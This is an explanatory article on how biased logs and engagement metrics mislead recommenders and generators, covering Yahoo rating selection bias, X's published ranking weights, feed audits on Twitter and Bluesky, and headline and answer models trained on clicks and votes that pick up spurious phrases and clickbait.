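Suppose a fifth of listeners would give a song five stars and the rest would give it three, so the true average is 3.4. If 90% of the first group rate the song but only 40% of the second do, half of all listeners rate it, and the covariance between whether a listener rates the song and the stars they would give it is 0.16. The average rating in the log is therefore 3.4 + 0.16/0.5 = 3.72. A model trained on the log will overestimate how much the next listener will like the song, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not correct the error.

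In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) compared ratings people chose to enter with ratings of randomly selected songs on Yahoo's LaunchCast, an internet radio service whose listeners could rate songs from one to five stars. In 2006 they asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same 5,400 people had already chosen to enter for songs in that set. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports that, in Yahoo's data, one star was the most common rating people chose to enter and five stars the second most common, whereas the ratings of random songs became steadily rarer from one star to five.

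Participants also said how often they rated songs. 94% said "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated, and just over a third for songs they felt neutral about. About 1,700 ratings existed in both sets and the two versions agreed well, so people were not simply harsher in the study.

The comparison mixes two causes. Listeners chose which songs to rate, and LaunchCast used their ratings to decide what to play, so they also heard more of what they liked. Both causes bias the log in the same direction. Held-out ratings have the same bias, and Marlin and colleagues point out that the error measured on them can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the error over all songs.

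### What users believe about things they cannot see

People often choose without knowing everything that matters to them, and fill the gaps with guesses. Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2022 paper, show how these guesses can make a feature look predictive. Their example is a shopper considering a vintage coat online, who sees its material and a stylised photograph but not the year of manufacture. The shopper works with a perceived value,

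$$\tilde v(x,r\mid e)=\sum_{\bar x}v(x,\bar x,r)\;p(\bar x\mid x,r,e)$$

Here $x$ is the coat's visible properties, $r$ is what the platform adds, such as the photograph, and $\bar x$ is what the shopper can't see. The shopper's belief $p$ about $\bar x$ can depend on the environment $e$, such as which retailer is selling the coat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coat costs $50 and is worth $100 to a shopper if it dates from the 1960s but $20 if it is a modern copy. At a retailer where shoppers think 80% of such coats are genuine, the coat's expected value to them is $84, so they buy it. At a retailer where they think 30% are genuine, its expected value is $44, so they don't. If the trusted retailer happens to use sepia photographs, sepia will predict sales in the combined log. But adding a sepia filter at the other retailer would not increase its sales, because it would not change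 what shoppers there believe about the coats.

Shoppers might instead take the sepia photograph as evidence that a coat is old. The filter would then cause purchases, but a buyer who received a modern copy would be no better off. Depending on what users believe, the same feature can therefore be a spurious correlate, or it can affect the metric without affecting the target.

Giving the model more data about the coat can make it worse. If the platform has the year of manufacture, the model may use it to explain purchases even though no shopper saw it. Feder and colleagues used synthetic data to test how much accuracy a model loses by relying on the wrong feature. One feature alone allowed 75% accuracy, and adding a spurious one raised this to 78% under training conditions. In new conditions, accuracy fell to 50% for simulated users who suspected the platform of choosing an item's description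 to fit its recommendation. For users who believed the recommendation was based on the item, accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. The researchers built the spurious correlation into the data, so the experiment doesn't show how often real beliefs produce one.

### When the model's choices fill the next log

A ranker that sorts by raw click rates can keep a weaker item on top indefinitely. Suppose again that users always notice the item in the top slot but notice the one in the second slot only 60% of the time. If 10% of users who notice the top item click it, its click rate is 10%. A better item, which 15% of those who notice it would click, has a click rate of only 0.6 × 15% = 9% in the second slot. The ranker keeps this order, and the next log shows the same pattern. The lower item can overtake the top one only if users who notice it are at least 1.67 times as likely to click it.

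Thumbtack ran this risk because its ranker used each professional's past contact rate as an input, so old positions affected both the model's inputs and the responses it learned to predict. The company already gave extra credit for contacts in low positions, but its old estimates of position bias made that credit too large. After the swap experiment, Demsyn-Jones's team recalculated the rates with the measured curve, which reduced the extra credit. In an A/B test, a ranker with the new rates raised the share of visitors who contacted a professional by 1.6% and the share who found a match by 1.7%. The new ranker also had a few other new inputs, but they mattered less to its predictions.

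Longer loops are harder to observe, so researchers often simulate them. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase records and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. In a larger study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) revised the finding about individual variety. They simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and regularly retrained six or more kinds of recommender on the simulated choices. At each choice, a user followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently. Users who followed it more often had more varied consumption than those who followed it less. But with every recommender and on both data sets, each user's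 consumption became less varied over time at any fixed probability.

The design of the simulated users may explain some of this narrowing. When they chose independently, 40% of their options were globally popular items and another 40% came from their own history, which would tend to reinforce old habits even without a recommender.

Feedback can also distort A/B tests of a model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a new algorithm that puts more weight on how long people stay, and so recommends more long videos. If the old and new algorithms both retrain on the pooled log, the old one learns from responses that only the new one would have collected, so the test no longer compares how the two would perform alone.

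Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs that data from one algorithm's users can affect what another algorithm recommends. Their experiment, on a recommender with millions of users, assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or one that boosted recently published content. Among countries with the existing algorithm, users engaged more with the boosted items in countries whose past consumption overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. The experiment did not randomise this overlap, so other similarities between countries could explain part of the pattern. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data would prevent the problem, but it would leave each with less data, which might harm one's performance more than the other's.

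Retraining can sometimes correct a text generator's mistakes. If a model adds "affordable" to Airbnb titles regardless of price, a new log made up only of these titles will show no benefit from the word, and retraining on that log will remove the credit the word had received. A ranker's mistakes last longer because the items it wrongly demotes stop collecting responses. Retraining does not help with clickbait wording, because it does raise clicks and will do so again in the next log.

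### What randomising the display removes

Showing items at random, or in a random order, deals with some of these problems but not others:

- Position: a random order removes the link between an item's features and its rank. Thumbtack preferred small swaps to a full shuffle, partly because visitors who noticed a shuffled list might stop trusting the order and browse differently.
- Exposure and popularity: random selection removes the old system's influence on which items get a chance, but only for items in the random pool. An item that is famous for other reasons will still attract clicks.
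- Who responds: random display leaves this bias in place, because a user who hears a random song can still decline to rate it. The Yahoo study avoided the problem by collecting a rating for every assigned song, though its participants were volunteers.
- Beliefs: these remain too. Randomising photographs at one shop measures how they affect that shop's customers, and more suspicious customers elsewhere may react differently.
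- Feedback: random display stops the current model from choosing what enters that part of the log. It does not undo the habits and reputations that earlier recommendations have already shaped.

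## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

YouTube used to recommend the videos that people were most likely to click. This rewarded misleading thumbnails, which attract clicks without giving viewers what they came for. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, gave an example on the company's blog in 2021 of a video whose thumbnail suggested footage of a Wimbledon match but which showed someone in a bedroom talking about it. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video, and Goodrow wrote that views immediately fell by 20%.

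Viewers soon abandon a video like that, so it gets little watch time. But a minute that viewers regret adds as much watch time as a minute they value. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. Ratings measure satisfaction better than watch time does, but viewers choose whether to answer, just as listeners chose which songs to rate on Yahoo's LaunchCast.

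In January 2018, Facebook changed its metric to what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. The points were meant to favour conversation, but they also rewarded quarrels, since ten long, angry comments earned as much as 300 likes. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook researchers that it had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80% because of the change.

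Facebook's feed ranking at first gave an angry-face reaction five points, the same as a heart. According to documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021, the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before, which suggests that three years of rewarding angry reactions had not increased activity.

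### How X adds up its predictions

Twitter published its engagement formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. After the company became X, it replaced that ranker and was slower to publish the new numbers. It released code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. An update in May named more than sixty parameters without giving their values. The code did not compile when the software developer Björn Roberg tried to build it, according to his post *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026).

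X finally published the values on 13 August, in its xai-org/x-algorithm repository on GitHub. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, describes how the ranker builds the "For You" feed each time a user opens it:

1. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and two others search the rest of the site.
2. A model called Phoenix narrows millions of candidates down to a small set.
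3. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how likely this user is to take each of more than a dozen actions on each post. X (2026) adapted it from its language model Grok-1.
4. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It then adjusts the scores. It multiplies those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it lowers repeated posts by one author so that no account fills the feed.

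These are some of the weights in the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so the chance of a report subtracts less than half as much as the chance of a like adds. Some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

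Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a gardening tip and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The tip scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075. A post insulting the user's political party has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an indignant reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks higher. The insulting post would rank below the tip if the user had more than about a 0.22% chance, or one in 450, of pressing "Not interested". The order therefore depends on whether annoyed users reply or press the button, and only the button presses give the ranker evidence that a post annoys them.

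*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide, lists parts of the system that X still hasn't published, including the trained weights of the live Phoenix model, the advertising auction and the way X assembles a user's history. Outsiders can check how X combines its predictions, but they can't compute what it predicts for a particular person and post. Researchers have to collect real feeds to find out what such a ranker promotes.

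### What Twitter's ranker promoted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised feed, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read the roughly twenty tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant and its hostility to the other side.

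The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The table gives the main differences between the two feeds. Each difference is measured in standard deviations of that outcome in the chronological feed, and a positive number means the outcome was higher in the engagement-ranked feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
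| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship of the tweet | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed left readers feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey asked about. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier but less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers bring users back. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets themselves, and its labels showed the same overall pattern.

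The last row is the most important for judging the metric. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking raised engagement, with people spending more time on the site than they did with the chronological feed. Yet users said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and they wanted the political ones less. Engagement and users' stated wishes therefore moved in opposite directions for political tweets, but not overall.

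The chronological feed contains only accounts a person follows, while the ranked feed can include others, so part of each difference may come from which accounts were included rather than how Twitter ordered the tweets. The audit also can't show whether anger itself attracted responses or whether angry tweets tended to cover subjects that people respond to anyway. This uncertainty matters less for a model that ranks tweets than it would for one that writes them, as with "affordable" in Airbnb titles. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and they may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets.

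### How the same metric can help overall and hurt in politics

A small model reproduces the pattern in the last row. Let $V$ be how much a reader values a post and $A$ how provocative it is, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Suppose both produce engagement:

$$M=aV+bA,\qquad a,b>0$$

The covariance between what readers value and what the ranker maximises is then

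$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,M)=a+br$$

Take $a=1$ and $b=2$, so provocation counts twice as much as value. If $r=-0.4$, the covariance is 0.2, and the correlation between value and engagement is about 0.11. Sorting by engagement picks posts that are slightly better than average. If provocative posts are a little more unwelcome, with $r=-0.6$, the covariance is −0.2 and the correlation about −0.12, so the same ranker picks posts that are slightly worse than average. In both cases, the posts it picks are more provocative than average.

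These numbers are invented, and Milli and colleagues did not fit such a model to their tweet data. But $b$ is a real causal effect, like the effect of the restaurant's card terminal on tips, so even a ranker that predicted $M$ perfectly would make the same choices. The choices would improve only if the ranker maximised something else.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tried one such change on the tweets they had already collected. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan, and fewer of them attacked the other side.

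Most of that political improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but roughly the same amount towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. Removing opponents' tweets may count as a success if the goal is to satisfy users, but not if it is to expose them to opposing views.

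Reducing hostility may not require showing people more of their own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less hostility and no more tweets from people's own side. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's ranker had already selected, whereas a platform could look for civil posts from the other side among millions. This part of the study was exploratory, and participants never used the new feed, so it can't show whether they would have enjoyed it or kept coming back.

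### Replies that go against a user's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with a different kind of stated preference, the broad values people say they live by. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and personal success, and a browser extension collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They looked only at followed accounts, so posts from strangers could not produce the difference, as they might have in the earlier audit.

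They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the gap between a value's rank in a person's own list and its rank in the feed, then for 19 values without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{1140}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their values, averaging 0.30, but what X's ranker promoted from among those posts did not, averaging −0.15. The ranker promoted posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts expressing care for others and concern for nature. The average for what it promoted was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence that the feed works against its users' values is much stronger for Democrats.

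To explain this, the researchers looked at what participants did in the next 24 hours:

| Agreement between a user's values and the posts they chose to | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted content that fit their values, but their replies depended little on fit. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to argue, that X then shows them more posts like the ones they replied to, and that those posts provoke more replies.

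The account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 labelled responses from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of responses, which would be about 65, and the correlations for replies are close to zero. X may also have changed the 2023 weights before the study. In the August 2026 release, a reply counts ten times as much as a like, which would weaken the loop but still allow it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested the mechanism causally.

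Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper does. The likes and reposts suggest the opposite. It is better supported to conclude that different actions carry different information, so adding them up with a heavy weight on replies can promote posts that few people would endorse.

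A mismatch with someone's values is also weaker evidence of harm than a tweet they say they don't want. A person who cares about nature can use X to follow football, and people can read their opponents on purpose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose how much weight each value got in ranking their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from their engagement-ranked ones.

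### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers outside X can't change its ranker, but Bluesky, a similar site, lets anyone build a feed. William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago used this to run a field experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 Democratic and Republican users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one, which the team called "diversified extremity", made extreme users and people who post constantly less prominent.

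The engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, reports a 57.3% rise in political posts alone after the election, so the 80% probably applies to outrage. People with the engagement feed also came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party.

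Yet they didn't post, like or share differently from the other groups, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or moralised posts at all, so the participants' own behaviour can't have promoted them. Brady's explanation is that a small number of very active accounts produce most extreme posts and most responses to them, and that the ranker promotes posts as if those responses reflected what the wider community likes. If so, the responses came largely from people other than those who had to read the posts. A metric can therefore mislead not only because people respond to things they don't value, as with indignant replies, but also because it counts mostly the people who respond a lot.

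The third feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed. According to Kellogg Insight, it did this by making a few accounts less prominent, without filtering for content. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is evidence that people won't find a calmer feed dull, but Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is too short to tell whether they would stay.

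Users of the engagement feed judged less accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two university accounts contradict each other on the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was, and Brady suggests this was because they had seen so many people object. The other account reports that they thought it was more tolerant.

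### Whether the feed changes opinions

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change what they think. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about each side immediately after each tweet, so the answers are weak evidence of how they will feel a month later. They cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. A review, *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, likewise reports that returning to chronological order has not reduced polarisation, but adds that critics say undocumented changes to content during those studies confounded the results.

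An experiment on X did find an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to Nature Asia (2026).

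This asymmetry may partly explain why experiments that turn a ranker off find so little effect. Accounts that someone followed because of the ranker still appear in their chronological feed. The chronological baseline in the audit of Twitter also contained accounts that people may have found through the ranker, so the audit may understate the ranker's effect over several years.

### What behaviour reveals and surveys miss

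Economists have traditionally trusted what people do (their revealed preferences) over what they say they want (their stated preferences). People can easily say they want serious journalism without reading any, and a survey participant may give the answer that the researcher seems to hope for. Behaviour can also reveal interests that researchers didn't think to ask about. Someone who watches three videos on repairing clocks has shown YouTube an interest they might never have mentioned on a questionnaire. Platforms also have engagement data for nearly every user and item, whereas survey answers are rare and therefore harder to predict.

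The strongest objection is that people make many of these choices without much thought. If clicks expressed considered wishes, asking people to reflect should produce the same ranking, but for political tweets it did not. This doesn't prove that the reflective answer is the true one. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people more content from their own political side. An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking increased people's exposure to others of their own race and religion, while stated preferences reduced it. People may defend favoring their own political side on reflection, but they may favor their own ethnic group without meaning to. Both kinds of evidence are biased, and which is more biased depends on the subject.

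The 2023 study *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gave some people recommendations based on what they actually wanted to read and others recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind of article and enjoyed it more, so the clicks were not simply mistakes. But people who got the second kind felt they had spent their time better, found the recommendations more helpful, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

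Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to rank by clicks even when users would prefer they didn't. That reason weakens if the recommendations people enjoy in the moment make them less likely to return. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds, and people kept liking and sharing as much as before.

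## Headline and answer writers trained on clicks and votes

A model that writes headlines or answers can put whatever features earned clicks or votes into everything it produces, whereas X's ranker can promote an angry post only if somebody has written one. Researchers have measured this effect in language models trained on forum votes and on a news site's clicks. The clicks came from randomised tests, so differences between stories or audiences should not have distorted what the model learned, but it still learned to write clickbait.

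### "Happy Monday!"

Readers vote on answers on Academia Stack Exchange, a forum for questions about university life. Engineers can turn the scores into training data by pairing two answers to the same question and marking the higher-scoring one as better. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 as one step in training an assistant, before tuning it on human feedback. Loghmani asked what happens when votes are the only feedback.

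Answers posted on Mondays have higher average scores than those posted on Fridays, more likely because the forum is busier early in the week than because people write better answers then. The scores of questions follow the same pattern, and they rise and fall with the number of views. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove this confounder, because people may have posted the two answers on different days.

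Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" as a marker to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. No voter had ever seen the phrase, so it could not have influenced the votes. In the training pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%. Loghmani trained a small, 360-million-parameter language model to imitate the forum's answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then trained it with DPO on 11,886 pairs. Each version of the model answered 3,000 new questions, and the table shows averages over several runs.

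| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the forum | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the share of the model's answers containing "Happy" was close to the share of answers that people post on Mondays, about one in seven. DPO then raised the share containing "Happy" by more than half. The share containing "Monday" rose less, so the model was often writing "Happy" without "Monday".

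A 52% win rate could be enough to do this. Loghmani set $\beta$ to 0.1, and at that setting the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective would raise "Happy" from 13.7% to about 26%, if the phrase always carried the same small advantage. The advantage may be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed 1,845 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. DPO learns from the split in its training data, whether or not it would recur in another sample.

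Because Loghmani planted the phrase, the experiment can't show how often ordinary posts contain such markers. One sample answer suggests a marker that occurs naturally. A student had asked how to get professors to reply to every point in an email, and the DPO model's answer used bold type and linked twice to a Wikipedia page on reciprocity. Loghmani thinks the model had learned to associate formatting and references with high scores. The links didn't help the student, though relevant references may well earn votes because they help readers.

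### One headline from each test

Upworthy, unlike Stack Exchange, has experiments against which to check what a model learned. Its editors wrote several "packages" for each article, each with a headline and usually an image, and the site showed them to visitors at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

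Loghmani used the archive to estimate how much a firm loses by having only ordinary logs. Some models trained on pairs of headlines from the same test to predict which had the higher click-through rate. Others had only one headline from each test, as in an ordinary log. Loghmani then scored both kinds on pairs from other tests using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of winners from losers. The largest model scored 0.82 after training on pairs and 0.74 after training on single headlines. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap stayed roughly the same.

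Confounding can't explain the whole gap. The models trained on pairs had almost four times as many headlines to learn from, 27,745 compared with 7,285 for the single-headline models. They were also trained on the task that Loghmani tested, using pairs with a statistically significant winner. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same number of headlines. Even so, 0.74 is well above guessing, so the single headlines contained useful information about what makes people click.

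That information is harder to use without experiments. When Loghmani used held-out clicks to choose the penalty on large weights, the penalty was too weak. Larger models generally needed a stronger penalty, and with the penalty fixed, increasing the model's size eventually made its predictions worse. An engineer therefore can't find the right penalty on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

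Picking the winner from a pair with a clear difference is also easier than the choice an editor faces. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked models to pick the best headline in each test from an average of about four. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was right 47% of the time, and GPT-4, given no examples, was right 38% of the time. These are 2024 models, but the result shows that even thousands of randomised tests left much about clicks unexplained.

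Loghmani suggests that changes in Upworthy's audience confounded the log, and points to a rise in traffic around a US election "toward the end of 2023". That date is wrong, because the archive ends in April 2015. Loghmani may have meant the end of 2013, but there was no US national election that autumn. Upworthy's growth is a simpler explanation, since Matias and colleagues note that people were calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world by then.

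Some tests from those months may also not have been fully randomised. According to Matias (2024), between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 a cache probably showed every visitor the same headline until the stored copy of the page expired, and then switched to the next one. Rival headlines would then have run at different times, so the time of day could have affected which one won. The fault may have affected 22% of the tests. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. The filtering steps that Loghmani describes would not have removed the affected tests, so the experimental set probably includes some pairs that were not fully randomised.

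### When the log gets the direction wrong

A model can often pick the better of two headlines and still be wrong about how individual features affect clicks, which matters once it writes headlines itself. The preprint *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* tested 50 features of language in 7,797 Upworthy experiments and 153,787 experiments at 398 news outlets. The researchers compared each feature's correlation with click-through rates against its effect in the experiments. The two pointed in opposite directions 20–50% of the time, and at 50% the correlation is no better than chance at predicting whether a feature raises or lowers clicks.

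A simple model shows why one headline per story isn't enough. Let $y_{ij}$ be the click-through rate of headline $j$ for story $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the headline has some feature and 0 if not. Suppose that

$$y_{ij}=s_i+\tau x_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the appeal of the story, $\tau$ is the effect of the feature and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If a site has tested several headlines for the story, an analyst can subtract the story's averages, marked with bars:

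$$y_{ij}-\bar y_i=\tau\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)+(\varepsilon_{ij}-\bar\varepsilon_i)$$

Comparing headlines for the same story cancels out the story's appeal. If each story has only one headline, this comparison is impossible, and the analyst has to compare different stories.

Suppose that 1% of visitors click on stories about illness and 2% on stories about animals, and that putting "heartbreaking" in the headline adds 0.1 percentage points to either rate. A site publishes equal numbers of both, and its editors use the word in 60% of illness headlines and 20% of animal headlines. The average click-through rate is then 1.35% with the word and 1.67% without it, so the word appears to reduce clicks even though it increases them. At another site, where editors use the word in 20% of illness headlines and 60% of animal headlines, the averages are 1.85% and 1.33%, which exaggerates the word's effect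 about fivefold.

The preprint found a similar reversal in real data. Correlations underestimated the experimental effects in one of the two data sets and overestimated them in the other, so a firm can't correct its estimates by shrinking them all by a standard amount. Platform fixed effects, which essentially limit comparisons to headlines from the same outlet, did not remove the bias. They would make no difference in the invented example, because each site publishes both kinds of story.

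Some of the disagreement may be noise. If a feature has almost no effect, the two estimates can differ in sign by chance, so the 20–50% range does not measure confounding alone. But a writer trained on the log would still get those features wrong.

Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates the effect of known confounders and subtracts it from the reward. A more obvious option for firms that already run experiments is to train on the results.

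### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

In the working paper *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) trained a model to write headlines using the results of Upworthy's tests. According to the latest version, *From What Works to Why It Works*, ordinary fine-tuning on those results raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary.

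In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a slide presentation of the project, Sudhir (2026) identifies the ordinary method as DPO and reports a 10- to 25-fold increase in clickbait phrases. The trained model overused the five most common words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

The word could have spread this far with only a modest advantage in the tests. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the exact solution would raise the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7% provided that those headlines beat otherwise equal ones about 62% of the time.

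### Giving the model reasons

Wang and colleagues thought the trouble was that the model had learned which headlines won but not why. Their method, knowledge-guided alignment, adds a set of explanations to the training:

1. A reasoning model reads small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes reasons why the winners did better. It might suggest that they open a curiosity gap by withholding something readers want to know, focus on a protagonist, or include a detail that matters to the audience.
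2. The researchers test each proposed reason by how much it improves the generated headlines across the whole training set, since some of the reasons will be wrong.
3. A search through combinations of the surviving reasons finds the set that works best together. The result is a block of text, $K$.
4. Fine-tuning then makes the model's output depend on $K$ as well as on the article, so the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,K)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

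$\beta$ limits how far the policy moves, and Wang and colleagues intend $K$ to determine the direction. This could help because there are many ways to write a headline about a protagonist or open a curiosity gap, while a model that has learned only to prefer "shocking" can only use that word.

Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines in 38% of judgements and those from ordinary fine-tuning in 31.5%. Excluding the 30.5% of judgements that favoured neither, the new method won about 55%. This lead is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

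The new method also reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary, without explicit instructions to avoid them. It helped most when training data were scarce, and Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with just a quarter of the tests. The researchers tried several alternatives, including reasons supplied by human experts, four other systems for generating hypotheses, and a direct penalty on clickbait, but none improved every measure at once.

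The validation step tests whether a reason leads to better headlines by the researchers' measures, so this is more than asking a language model for plausible explanations. But the preferences of people judging headlines don't show whether readers would be happier with the articles, since a curiosity gap can make people click on an article that disappoints them.

### Why random assignment did not prevent it

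Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines to readers rather than varying one word at a time. In one of the tests that Ye and colleagues reproduce, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A rival headline, which called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 34 from 2,734. The test is good evidence that the second headline attracted more clicks, but we can't tell from it whether readers responded to the celebrity, the threat of catastrophe or the idea of one person standing in the way.

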